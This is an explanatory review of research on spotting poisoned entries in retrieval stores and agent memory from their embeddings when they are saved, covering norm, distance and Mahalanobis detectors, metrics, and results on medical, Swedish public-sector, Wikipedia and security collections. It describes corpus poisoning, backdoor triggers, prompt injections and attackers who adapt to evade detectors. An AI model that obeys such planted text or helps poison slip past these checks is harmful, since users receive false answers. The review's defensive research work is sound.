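# Detecting poisoned documents by their embeddings when they are stored: the evidence

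## How documents are stored as embeddings, and how a detector is scored

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages relevant to a question from a store of documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model can then answer from manuals, news or company files that its training didn't cover. However, anyone who can add text to the store can influence the answers. A poisoned document is an entry that an attacker adds to the store for that purpose. One proposed defence checks each new entry's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, before the system saves the entry, and flags the entry if those numbers look abnormal.

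### From document to answer

A RAG system first cuts its documents into passages. In *PoisonedRAG*, a peer-reviewed study presented at USENIX Security in 2025, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) cut English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. A model called an encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are near each other. The five encoders compared in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, a preprint by Pathak and Sharma (2026), produce between 384 and 1,024 numbers per text. A vector database stores each embedding with its passage.

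When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding as well, and a retriever looks for the stored embeddings most similar to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey preprint, write the step as

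R(q, D) = Top_k { σ(E(q), E(D_i)) },

where E is the encoder, σ the similarity measure, q the question and D the collection of documents D_i. The retriever returns the k best matches, often five or ten, and the model reads them before it answers.

As an example, a shop's help desk might store three entries, each with an embedding of only two numbers. A customer asks how long a refund takes, and the encoder maps the question to (0.8, 0.6). Every embedding here has length 1, so the cosine of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The entry on refund times has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), so its cosine with the question is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

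| Entry | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Refund times | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Exchanges | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Staff parking | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |
| Poisoned entry, added later | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |

With k = 2, the model at first receives the entries on refund times and exchanges. After the attacker adds the fourth entry, that entry ranks second, so the model receives one genuine passage and one poisoned one.

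AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, often keep a similar store of notes from past sessions, called agent memory. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026), a preprint, tests a system in which an extraction step goes through a conversation turn by turn and writes what seems worth keeping to a vector database. For each later question, the system retrieves the ten most similar notes, using a ranking that does not measure whether a note is trustworthy.

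### Who can write to a store

Few stores have a single trusted author. Pathak and Sharma point to public wikis and forums, crawled web pages, user uploads, customer support tickets, and knowledge bases that many people maintain. Zou and colleagues add company insiders, and cite an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Agent memory is open to anyone whose text ends up in a conversation, so a sentence planted in one session can return in a later one as a remembered fact.

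Researchers disagree about how much an attacker can write. *DenialRAG* (2026), a preprint on single-document attacks, describes a realistic attacker as someone who can edit one public paragraph, create one indexed page or change one knowledge-base entry, but cannot reliably place several coordinated documents. Pathak and Sharma think coordination is realistic too, because an attacker can add ten short passages gradually and from different accounts. The disagreement matters for detection because a group of similar entries leaves a pattern that a single entry does not.

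### How few documents suffice

A poisoned document has to rank among the top k for the target question and then change the answer. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and they compared texts built to meet both with texts that met only one. A stored copy of the question itself was always retrieved, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of questions. False passages that were not adjusted for retrieval filled about half of the retrieved slots and succeeded for 69% of questions. Texts built to meet both conditions succeeded for 97% of 100 target questions, with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model. The researchers had added five texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 passages.

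The size of a store gives almost no protection, because only the passages nearest the question compete for the k places. With k = 5, five poisoned texts among 2.7 million took nearly all of those places. Storing more good passages near the question does help. In the preprint *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini on 100 target questions they chose from the same public dataset, Natural Questions, and measured a 62% success rate. The rate fell to 11% when they stored more passages containing the correct answer, and to 3% when they added still more.

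The attack's success also depends on the model that answers the questions. In the preprint *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that five poisoned texts per question succeeded for 23% to 40% of questions with GPT-4o and for 77% to 87% with the older Llama-2-13B, depending on the question set. The 97% success rate from 2024 is therefore best read as a result about the models of that time.

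Some of these rates are also too high because of how researchers count. Most studies record a success whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. In the preprint *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) placed one poisoned passage per question and found the attacker's answer in 60 of 100 outputs. A second language model, acting as judge, classed 35 of the 100 as endorsing that answer and nine as uncertain, so a single passage still changed about a third of the answers. Zou and colleagues checked their own counts by hand and found a smaller gap for GPT-4, 97% against 92% by hand, but they used five poisoned texts, which left little else in the model's input. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a preprint, limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results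 than earlier attacks.

### Three aims and the traces they leave

*UniC-RAG* (2025), a preprint, sorts attacks into single-query attacks, multiple-query attacks and backdoors, according to which questions the attacker wants to target. This helps a defender because each type puts the poisoned entry in a different place in the embedding space.

An attacker who targets one question needs an entry close to that question and has no reason to bring it near any other. If the attacker adds several such entries, they end up close to one another. Jiao and colleagues examined 900 cases where a retriever returned poisoned documents, and in 896 of them the poisoned documents were closer to each other than to the legitimate ones beside them. Their detector removes only clusters of three or more documents, so it misses a lone poisoned document.

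An attacker who wants one entry to be retrieved for many questions needs its embedding to be near many queries. An entry that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries is called a hub. A defender can look for hubs by keeping a set of sample queries, called sentinel queries, and testing how often a new entry would be retrieved for them.

Backdoor entries are retrieved only when a query contains a trigger, a word or phrase that the attacker has chosen, so a set of ordinary sentinel queries does not reveal them. Published backdoors vary widely in how well they work. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the AgentPoison attack made the system refuse to answer 99% of the questions containing its trigger, compared with 35% for BadRAG and none for Phantom.

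### Far from documents, close to queries

An outlier detector works only if poison lies far from normal documents. But poison must lie close to queries to be retrieved, and queries tend to be about the same subjects as the documents. In the help-desk example, the average of the three legitimate embeddings points in the direction (0.53, 0.85). The entry on refund times has a cosine similarity of almost 1 to that average, the poisoned entry 0.75, the entry on exchanges 0.53 and the one on staff parking 0.36. A detector that flags whatever lies farthest from the average would flag staff parking first, then exchanges, and only then the poison.

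Detection can be easier in hundreds of dimensions than in two, because an entry can be close to a question and still lie in an unusual direction compared with documents. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; later published at the peer-reviewed conference ICML) found that the legitimate passages retrieved for medical questions are often not very close to those questions, and that poisoned passages were closer. Neither the length of the embedding nor ordinary straight-line distance separated the two groups, but a distance that accounts for how widely clean documents spread in each direction did.

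In Pathak and Sharma's collection of 100,000 documents, an entry needed a cosine similarity of about 0.68 to a typical target question to rank among the question's top ten results. Their simulated poison reached about 0.98, which would stand out to anyone who knew the question, but the defender may not know it. An attacker also needs only about 0.68, so they can make the poison less similar to the question to help it look more normal.

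### What a check can know, and when

Write time is the moment before the system saves a new entry. A check at that point can use the entry's text and embedding, its source if the system records one, the documents already in the store, other entries in the same batch, and sentinel queries. It has no real query to use, because no user has retrieved the entry yet.

Read time is when a query arrives and the retriever returns stored entries for it. A check at this point can compare those entries with the query and with one another, and can consult a log of which earlier queries retrieved them. A check at answer time can also use the model's draft answer and, in some systems, a record of the model's internal activity.

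A write-time check sometimes has more information than a later one. In Bhowmik's agent, the write-time check receives the whole conversational turn and the speaker's name, while at read time only a short extracted note is left, without its context. A write-time check also runs only once per entry, whereas a read-time check has to run again for every question. When it works, a write-time check stops the poison before it reaches any user. Pathak and Sharma timed one set of write-time tests on groups of entries at 0.29 milliseconds per document, about a tenth of the time the database took to insert the document.

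### Recall, false alarms and thresholds

A detector gives each entry a score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose that 10,000 legitimate entries and 100 poisoned ones arrive, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Legitimate (10,000) | 100 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of poisoned entries that the detector flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate entries that it flags, here 1%. Even at these rates, fewer than half of the 190 alarms are real. If only 10 poisoned entries had arrived, about 9 of 109 alarms would be real. Poisoned entries are presumably rare in most stores, so a detector's usability depends largely on its false-positive rate, especially at production volumes.

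A false-positive rate also depends on whether it counts turns, notes or questions. Bhowmik ran several defences on ordinary conversations that contained no attack. A write-time check blocked 0.4% of turns, and a read-time check dropped 2.2% of the notes it judged. Because each question draws on ten notes, 14.9% of questions lost at least one note to the read-time check. Both checks used a language model rather than embeddings.

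Many papers report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned entry above a random legitimate one. Guessing gives 0.5. If two poisoned entries score 0.9 and 0.4 and three legitimate ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the poisoned entry scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it can hide a detector's failure at the threshold used in practice. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, a preprint on read-time filters, built a detector that at first missed none of the poisoned passages in a medical collection. They then changed the length of those passages while leaving the false claims intact. AUROC was still 0.953, but at its preset threshold the detector missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages. With the threshold reset to allow 5% false positives, it missed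 32.1%. Of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

Defenders usually set the threshold by scoring a calibration set of legitimate entries and choosing the value that only a small share of them exceeds. Pathak and Sharma used 5,000 documents and a target of 1%, so 50 documents scored above the threshold. With a set of 200, only two documents would determine the threshold, and a different sample could move it a long way. The false-positive rate on other data can also differ from the target. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated DRS, an outlier detector that works on embeddings, to a nominal 1% and measured an actual false-positive rate of 10.3%. For a filter based on how predictable a text is, the same nominal 1% gave an actual rate of 0.3%.

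A detector's recall depends on the attack used to test it. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector based on retrieval scores, with its threshold calibrated to 1% false positives. When one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned, the detector intercepted 59 of the 60 outputs that contained the attacker's answer. When all five were poisoned, it intercepted none, presumably because there were no normal scores to compare the poisoned ones with.

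That attacker had not tried to avoid the detector. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and shapes the poisoned entries to pass it. Security researchers usually assume such an attacker because they think a defence should not depend on its method staying secret. On one set of questions, Jiao and colleagues' detector removed all the poisoned documents of a standard attack and limited the attacker's success rate to 6%. When the attacker had access to the detector's feedback, the detector removed 72% of the poisoned documents and the success rate rose to 23%, compared with 77% with no defence.

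## Experiments that compare a new document with known clean ones

The most direct way to look for poison when a document is stored is to compare its embedding with those of documents the defender already trusts. The simplest published test uses only the length of the embedding vector. Another measures how far the new embedding is from the average clean one. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how much clean embeddings vary in each direction. Xian and colleagues reported near-perfect results on medical collections with a detector based on this distance.

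### The length of the embedding

The norm of an embedding is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The embedding (3, 4), for example, has a norm of 5. The norm has no effect on cosine similarity, but some retrievers rank passages by the dot product instead, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers. For a question q and a passage p, it equals

q · p = ‖q‖ ‖p‖ cos θ,

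where ‖q‖ and ‖p‖ are the norms of the two embeddings and θ is the angle between them. If two passages point in the same direction and one has twice the norm, it gets twice the score.

This gives some attackers a reason to produce long embeddings. No passage can be at a small angle to questions on many different subjects, but one with a large enough norm can still outrank the others. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, a peer-reviewed study, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that poisoned passages built against Contriever, a general-purpose encoder that uses the dot product, had embeddings with much larger norms than normal passages. They added 50 poisoned passages to about 2.7 million from Wikipedia, and at least one of the 50 reached the top 20 results for 99.4% of test questions.

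The researchers then capped the norm at 1.75 by shortening every longer embedding to that length. The attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 0.6%. Ordinary retrieval became slightly worse, as the share of questions with a correct passage in the top 20 fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. The cap changes how the retriever ranks passages and does not flag any of them. But it worked because the poison had unusually long embeddings, so a detector that flagged embeddings above a set norm would presumably have caught the same passages. Zhong and colleagues warned that poison aimed at a narrower set of questions might be harder to find this way.

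How well the norm separates poison from clean text depends on the encoder. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025), a peer-reviewed replication, measured norms in a collection of about 8,700 arguments. With Contriever, poisoned passages had an average norm of 8.51 and normal ones 1.69. With another encoder, Dragon+, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65, a difference of only 8%. The attack relied on large norms with Contriever, and it had little effect on Dragon+ in that experiment.

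An attacker gains nothing from a larger norm when the encoder uses cosine similarity. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), another peer-reviewed study, attacked nine popular encoders, five of which use cosine similarity, including the two most downloaded. It also tested a norm filter on a version of Contriever trained further on search data. The filter rejected any passage with a norm above the largest among legitimate passages, so it raised no false alarms on those passages. Without a filter, a single poisoned passage reached the top ten for all questions on the targeted subject with Contriever encoders. The filter removed the standard poison, but an attacker who took the filter into account still got a passage into the top ten for 9.6% of such questions. The researchers expected that attackers could improve on 9.6%.

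Some poisoned passages have ordinary embedding norms even when the attacker doesn't try to make them ordinary. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) studied an attacker who tampers with the encoder's training and then plants normal passages containing grammatical mistakes. The norm barely separated these passages from clean ones.

### Distance from the average document

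A defender can also average the embeddings of all clean documents and measure how far a new document's embedding is from that average. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a preprint, defines this distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity to the average. As in the help-desk example, this kind of test can flag legitimate entries before the poisoned one.

*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, warns that any method relying on embeddings alone may confuse poison with relevant documents. The scale of the score also varies between encoders. With E5, one of the encoders in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, even random pairs of texts have a high cosine similarity, so all documents are fairly close to the average and a threshold chosen for another encoder would be of little use.

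A more basic problem is that this distance treats every direction alike. Documents in a medical collection may differ a lot along one direction, for instance because some are about anatomy and others about drugs, so a new document far from the average in that direction would not be unusual. A much smaller distance could be suspicious along a direction where clean documents hardly differ.

### Mahalanobis distance

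Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by dividing the distance in each direction by how widely clean documents spread in that direction. In two dimensions, if the two numbers vary independently, the squared distance is

s = (x₁ − μ₁)² / v₁ + (x₂ − μ₂)² / v₂,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the clean documents and v₁ and v₂ are their variances, the usual measure of spread. Suppose that both averages are 0 and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The point (2, 0) scores 4 / 1 = 4. The point (0, 0.5) scores 0.25 / 0.01 = 25, although it is four times nearer to the centre. Clean documents often lie one or two units away in the first direction, but half a unit in the second is five standard deviations.

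The numbers in a real embedding do not vary independently, so the defender uses the covariance matrix S, a table that records the variance of each number and how each pair varies together. The defender can then measure distance along the directions in which the documents spread.

Estimating S is difficult because embeddings have so many numbers. Contriever produces 768 per text, so S has 295,296 different entries. If the defender has fewer than 768 clean documents, S will have zero variance in some directions, and the calculation will require dividing by zero. Even with more documents, the smallest variances are unreliable, and these affect the score most.

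Xian and colleagues dealt with this by shrinkage, a standard technique that moves each variance some of the way towards the average variance. Their score for a document with embedding x is

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_β⁻¹ (x − μ), with Σ_β = (1 − β) S + β (Tr(S) / d) I.

Here μ is the average clean embedding, d is the number of numbers in an embedding, Tr(S) is the sum of the variances, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The setting β lies between 0 and 1 and controls how far the variances move. In the example, the average variance is 0.505. With β = 0.1, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become 0.9505 and 0.0595, and the scores change as follows:

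| Shrinkage β | Score of (2, 0) | Score of (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.01 | 4.0 | 16.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 0.5 |

At a shrinkage of 0.1 the two points are equally suspicious, and above that the order reverses. At 1 the score ranks documents by ordinary straight-line distance and no longer uses any information about direction. Too much shrinkage therefore removes the reason for using the score, but too little leaves it dependent on badly estimated variances.

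### Poison in 225 medical set-ups

Xian and colleagues first measured how easily medical question-answering systems retrieve poisoned documents. They used three collections: about 126,000 passages from medical textbooks, about 301,000 from the clinical reference StatPearls, and a random sample of 2 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They combined these with three encoders: Contriever, SPECTER (built for scientific papers), and MedCPT (built for biomedical search). The questions came from three sets of medical exam questions and two sets of research questions.

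Each poisoned document combined one of these questions with one of five types of text: made-up personal details, made-up diagnoses, and three types of false passages, one for each of the three general question sets for which Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack had produced them. For each of the 225 combinations of three collections, three encoders, five question sets and five types of text, the researchers counted how often the poisoned document was among the top two results for its question.

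The rates ranged from 58% to 100%, and the type of inserted text made little difference. The longest questions, exam cases averaging 177 tokens (words or parts of words), gave rates of at least 95% in every combination. The shortest set, averaging 17 tokens, gave rates as low as 58% with Contriever. This makes sense if the embedding reflects the whole document, because the inserted text is a smaller part of a document that contains a long question.

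### Why inserted text leaves the poison close to its question

One might expect unrelated text to pull a document away from the question. Xian and colleagues found that it mostly moves the embedding sideways, at roughly a right angle to the question's embedding. They call this property orthogonal augmentation. If f is the encoder, q the question and p an inserted text whose embedding is nearly perpendicular to that of q, then

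f(q with p added) ≈ f(q) + v, where v · f(q) ≈ 0.

The dot product between the question and the poisoned document is then about f(q) · f(q), the dot product of the question with itself. For example, suppose the question's embedding is (1, 0) and the inserted text moves it to (1, 0.5). The dot product with the question is still 1. The cosine similarity falls to 0.89, which would still be enough to outrank most legitimate passages.

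The researchers tested this on exam questions by adding three sets of texts, ranging from very similar to rather different. The average angle between the movement and the question's embedding was between 92.5° and 99.1° with Contriever, and between 95.9° and 98.9° with MedCPT. With Contriever, the dot product of a question with itself averaged 2.95, and the added text changed it by only 0.05 to 0.13. The property held even for texts that were not close to perpendicular to the question, so it seems more general than the stated condition. The researchers also suggest that the angle gets closer to 90° as the texts become less alike, but the MedCPT averages do not follow that pattern consistently.

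With Contriever, by contrast, the five best legitimate matches from the textbooks were at an average angle of 69° to 72° to the question, depending on the question set. Their dot product with the question was 15% to 28% of the question's dot product with itself, which leaves a lot of room for a poisoned document to rank first.

The detector relies on the same gap. If clean documents are nearly perpendicular to questions, and poisoned documents stay near their questions, then poisoned documents should also be nearly perpendicular to clean ones. They should therefore lie in directions in which clean documents vary little, and Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive in those directions.

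This explanation fits Contriever better than MedCPT, where the angles between questions and their best legitimate matches averaged only 41° to 53°. The detector still worked with MedCPT. A right angle alone is also not enough, because the score depends on how much clean documents vary in the direction of the poison. The detection results therefore support the method more than they support the geometric explanation.

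### Anchor documents and detection rates

The detector needs a set of clean documents associated with the questions that the defender wants to protect. Xian and colleagues call it the anchor set. The procedure has five steps:

1. The defender chooses the questions to protect and collects clean documents associated with them.
2. The encoder turns these anchor documents into embeddings, and the defender calculates their average μ and covariance S.
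3. The defender chooses β by cross-validation, which means fitting the method on part of the data and checking it on the rest.
4. The defender scores every anchor document and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, so that 5% of them score higher.
5. The defender scores each new document and flags it if it is above the threshold.

With MedCPT and SPECTER, the detector found over 98% of the poisoned documents on all three medical collections, while the norm test found fewer than half.

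The norm test did about as well as the new detector only with Contriever, where it found over 95% of the poisoned documents. The researchers think this is because Contriever gives longer texts larger norms and the poisoned documents differed in length from the clean ones. The reason was different in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, where the attack had deliberately pushed up the similarity scores. The Contriever result might disappear in a collection where clean and poisoned documents are equally long.

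The choice of β mattered less than in the two-dimensional example. At values of 0.01 and below, the detector found 99% of the poison in the textbooks and in PubMed. At 0.1 it found 96% to 98%, and at 0.2, 95% to 98%. One likely reason is that real embeddings have hundreds of directions, and a poisoned document can be unusual in many of them at once. Still, a fall from 99% to 95% means five times as many poisoned documents get through.

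Xian and colleagues also tried the detector on PoisonedRAG and filtered out more than 95% of its poisoned texts. This is encouraging because another team designed the attack. But the researchers note that the simpler version of PoisonedRAG also combines the question with the attacker's text, and they do not say which version they tested. If they tested the simpler one, the result is little evidence that the detector catches poison made in other ways.

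Every poisoned document in the medical experiments contained a complete question, whereas textbooks and abstracts consist mostly of statements. The detector may have relied partly on this difference. If so, it would do worse in a store of forum posts or support tickets, where legitimate entries contain questions too. Testing poisoned documents without questions against the same anchors would help to settle this.

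### False alarms on new clean documents

A threshold at the 95th percentile flags 5% of the anchor documents by design. If new clean documents behave like the anchors, 10,000 of them will cause about 500 false alarms, five times as many as in the earlier example with a 1% rate. Even if the detector found 98 of 100 poisoned documents, only 16% of the flagged documents would be poisoned. A team adding a few hundred documents a month could check the flagged ones by hand, but 5% of a collection the size of the PubMed sample would be 100,000 documents.

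The true rate could be well above 5%, because the defender calculates the average and covariance from the same anchor documents that set the threshold. This fits the score to the anchors, so they tend to score lower than other clean documents. The effect is larger when there are fewer anchors. If 2,000 anchors with 768 numbers each follow a normal distribution and the defender uses no shrinkage, new clean documents from the same source would in theory score about 1.6 times as high as the anchors on average. The 95th percentile of the anchor scores would be only about 7% above their average, so the detector would flag nearly every new clean document. With 100,000 anchors, the average scores would differ by less than 1%.

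Real embeddings do not exactly follow a normal distribution, and shrinkage reduces the problem, so these figures illustrate a risk and are not an estimate for the published detector. A defender can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on separate clean documents. Xian and colleagues do not give the size of their anchor set or a false-positive rate for clean documents outside it. Their plots show clean and poisoned documents far apart, which suggests a higher threshold might have reduced false alarms without missing much poison. However, they do not report recall at a stricter threshold such as 1%.

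The preprint *MEMSAD* (2026) tested a Mahalanobis detector on agent memories. The detector flagged 96.4% of legitimate entries, and its AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.69, depending on the attack.

### Questions outside the protected set

The defender has to decide in advance which questions to protect, which may be realistic for a medical service. Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 questions that doctors might ask, and poison aimed at those questions succeeded about 92% of the time with Contriever on the PubMed sample. They took this as a sign that attackers can guess what users will ask, because medical questions follow standard patterns. A defender should be able to guess the same patterns and collect anchors for them.

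A question's subject seems to matter more than its exact wording. When GPT-4 rephrased the users' questions, poisoned documents built around the original wording still reached the top two results in most cases, although the rate fell as low as 52% in one combination. Anchors for one version of a question would therefore probably be useful for other versions, but the researchers did not test detection separately on rephrased questions.

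A general company assistant is harder to protect. Employees may ask about contracts, software, travel or staff parking, so the anchor set would have to include documents on all of these. Clean documents on any subject it omits may look abnormal and cause false alarms. But if the set covers every subject, its clean documents will vary in more directions, leaving fewer in which poison would stand out. The published experiments do not measure either effect, because they used medical collections and the defender already knew the questions.

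### Attackers who know the detector

Xian and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. They built their poisoned documents to be retrieved and did not try to make them resemble the anchors, so the detection rates above 98% apply to an attacker who is unaware of the defence. The attacker they describe could query the encoder and see the embeddings. If that attacker also had a rough idea of the anchor set, which might consist of public textbooks, they could estimate the detector's score before submitting a document.

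As in Pathak and Sharma's collection, such an attacker could probably make the poison in the medical collections less similar to the question and still have it rank highly, because the legitimate passages are not very similar to the question either. How much the detection rate would fall depends on whether real text can be both close enough to a question and typical of the anchors, which the medical experiments did not measure. The norm filter is the only test in this group with a published result against an informed attacker. That attacker recovered part of the success lost to the filter, but still succeeded much less often than without it.

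## How accuracy changes with the document collection

Xian and colleagues measured detection rates above 98% on medical collections, using poison that contained complete medical questions. A company that stores support tickets or legal files would need to know whether an outlier test also works on those. *TAD-Bench* (2025), a preprint that compares embedding-based detectors of unusual text in general, describes their ability to generalize across settings as insufficiently explored. The published tests on poisoned documents used stores of five to almost 100,000 documents, and the most encouraging result came from the smallest store.

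### A demonstration with five documents

In 2026 Amine Raji, who founded an AI security consultancy, published a demonstration of document poisoning on his blog, with code to reproduce it. His store held only five legitimate documents, one of which gave a company's correct financial figure, $24.7 million. He added three fabricated documents that presented $8.3 million as an official correction. The answering model, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then reported false figures 95% of the time, even though it had also received the correct document.

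Raji tested five defences, separately and then together. In the Hacker News discussion *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, he reported (as aminerj) that checking embeddings when documents were stored cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 20%. Stricter instructions to the model cut it only to 85%, and all five defences together cut it to 10%. Cleaning the text of incoming documents made no difference, according to a daily.dev summary of his article.

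The signal Raji describes is a group of documents that arrive at once, have very similar embeddings and refer to one another. In a store of five documents, three new ones about a single figure are an obvious group, but a real company's store contains many legitimate groups like this, such as successive drafts of a report. One Hacker News reader gave the example of a database of interviews in which the same person often repeats a point. The reader also worried that comparing each new document with all the stored ones would become slow, but this is probably a smaller problem because vector databases are designed to find similar embeddings quickly.

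Raji called the five-document store the "best case for the attacker", but it also makes poisoned documents easy to detect. The store is too small to give a useful false-positive rate, since a single false alarm would make the rate 20%.

Measuring how often the detector catches poison also requires many different attacks. Raji's percentages are all multiples of five, which would fit 20 runs per defence. If so, the 20% means four successes in 20 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. If every run used the same three documents, the detector would have given them the same scores each time, and the results would have varied mainly because the model's answers did. More runs would then narrow the range but reveal little more about the detector.

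Raji expects attackers to need proportionally more poisoned documents in a larger collection. Zou and colleagues' results contradict this, because five poisoned texts were enough to change an answer in a collection of 2.7 million passages. Three documents could therefore change an answer in a large collection, but the detector would have to distinguish them from thousands of groups of legitimate documents.

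When a reader described a very different collection, a store of classical Buddhist texts, Raji replied that a document contradicting those texts would stand out almost immediately. This seems doubtful because an embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, so the embedding of a false statement about a scripture would probably be close to those of true statements.

### How the result spread

Other websites soon repeated the figure without the conditions under which it was measured. Innocent (2026) wrote in *How to Secure RAG APIs*, an article on the software company Apidog's website, that embedding checks reduce attack success from 95% to 20%. The article credits the 95% to "research from security labs" and mentions neither Raji nor the size of his store. Wanda reposted it under the same title on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish articles. The daily.dev summary links to Raji's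 blog and mentions the three fabricated documents, but not that the store held only five others.

Innocent also attached the figure to a different detector, Isolation Forest. This method picks one of the numbers in the embeddings at random, splits the documents at a random value of that number, and repeats this on each part. A document that ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual. The code in the article fits the detector to all the documents in the store and assumes that 5% of them are abnormal. It then scores each new document without considering the others that arrived with it. Raji describes a signal that comes from several documents together, so his 20% is not evidence of how well this detector works. Innocent also writes that most systems aim for a false-positive rate of 5% to 10%, but gives no source.

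### The F1 score

The studies with larger collections report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines recall with precision. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are poisoned. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of poisoned documents that the detector flags, FP the number of legitimate documents it flags, and FN the number of poisoned documents it misses. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1, and a detector that finds no poison has an F1 of 0.

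The detector in the first section's example flagged 90 of 100 poisoned entries and 100 of 10,000 legitimate ones, so its F1 is 180 / 290 = 0.62. If only 10 poisoned entries had arrived and the detector had flagged nine of them, its F1 would be 18 / 119 = 0.15, even though its recall and false-positive rate would be the same. An F1 score therefore means little without the share of poisoned documents in the test, and scores from tests with different shares aren't comparable.

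Researchers often report the F1 score at the threshold that makes it highest. A defender couldn't choose a threshold that way without already knowing which documents are poisoned, so these scores are somewhat optimistic.

### Documents from the Swedish public sector

In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation*, Källman and Sjödahl (2026) worked on an assistant that AI Sweden provides for public-sector workers. Their collection had 23,638 passages from Swedish government and municipal documents, which include complex tables. They generated two types of poison, hate speech and prompt injections. Prompt injections are instructions placed in a document to override those from the model's operator.

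In their thesis, Källman and Sjödahl tested Isolation Forest and HDBSCAN, two embedding detectors that need no examples of poison. HDBSCAN groups embeddings in dense regions and treats those in sparse regions as outliers. They compared these detectors with two ready-made classifiers that work on the text itself, one for prompt injections and one for hate speech.

The classifiers did best on their own, with an F1 of 0.592 for prompt injections in documents from the national government. Källman and Sjödahl also tried a two-stage check, in which an embedding detector selected suspicious passages and a classifier then checked them. This saved time but was less accurate, partly because the classifier can't detect poison that the first stage misses. If the first stage flags 60% of the poison and the classifier detects 90% of that, the overall recall is 54%. The embedding detectors added little,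 even though the thesis lists the classifiers' language coverage among its limitations.

The type of poison probably explains part of this. An attacker can add hate speech to a previously correct passage, and a hateful sentence in a long passage about housing permits may hardly change the embedding. Legitimate passages in such a collection also vary a lot, so a table of budget figures might look more unusual among ordinary paragraphs than a poisoned paragraph does.

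HDBSCAN treats isolated documents as suspicious, so a large enough group of similar poisoned documents could pass as a normal cluster. The check that Raji describes depends on such a group and would miss a poisoned document that arrives alone. A defender who doesn't know how many documents the attacker will add can't rely on either method.

### Encyclopedia articles and security posts

*Semantic Chameleon*, by the independent researcher Scott Thornton, provides the most direct test of how changing the document collection affects detection accuracy. He applied the same detectors to 96,561 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and to 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. He encoded both collections with the same OpenAI model, which produces 1,536 numbers per text.

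Each attack used a pair of documents, one mostly harmless and one with harmful instructions. The attacks covered three scenarios: bypassing a login system, extracting data from a database, and overriding a language model's instructions. Thornton ran three trials of each scenario, for a total of nine attacks per collection.

He compared four detectors. The first measures the distance from the average document, and the second looks for documents that the retriever unusually often returns together. The third looks for rare words, and the fourth compares how often the retriever returns a document for sensitive and for ordinary queries. Their best F1 scores were:

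| Detector | Wikipedia articles | Security posts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Documents retrieved together | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Sensitive and ordinary queries | 0.632 | 0.171 |

All four did worse on the security posts than on Wikipedia. The size of the collection doesn't explain this, because with equal numbers of poisoned documents and equal false-positive rates, the larger Wikipedia collection would produce more false alarms and a lower F1.

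Thornton attributes the difference in accuracy to vocabulary. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are rare in an encyclopedia, so a document full of them stands out, but many legitimate security posts contain the same words. The rare-word detector is directly affected because it scores each document by how uncommon its words are in the collection.

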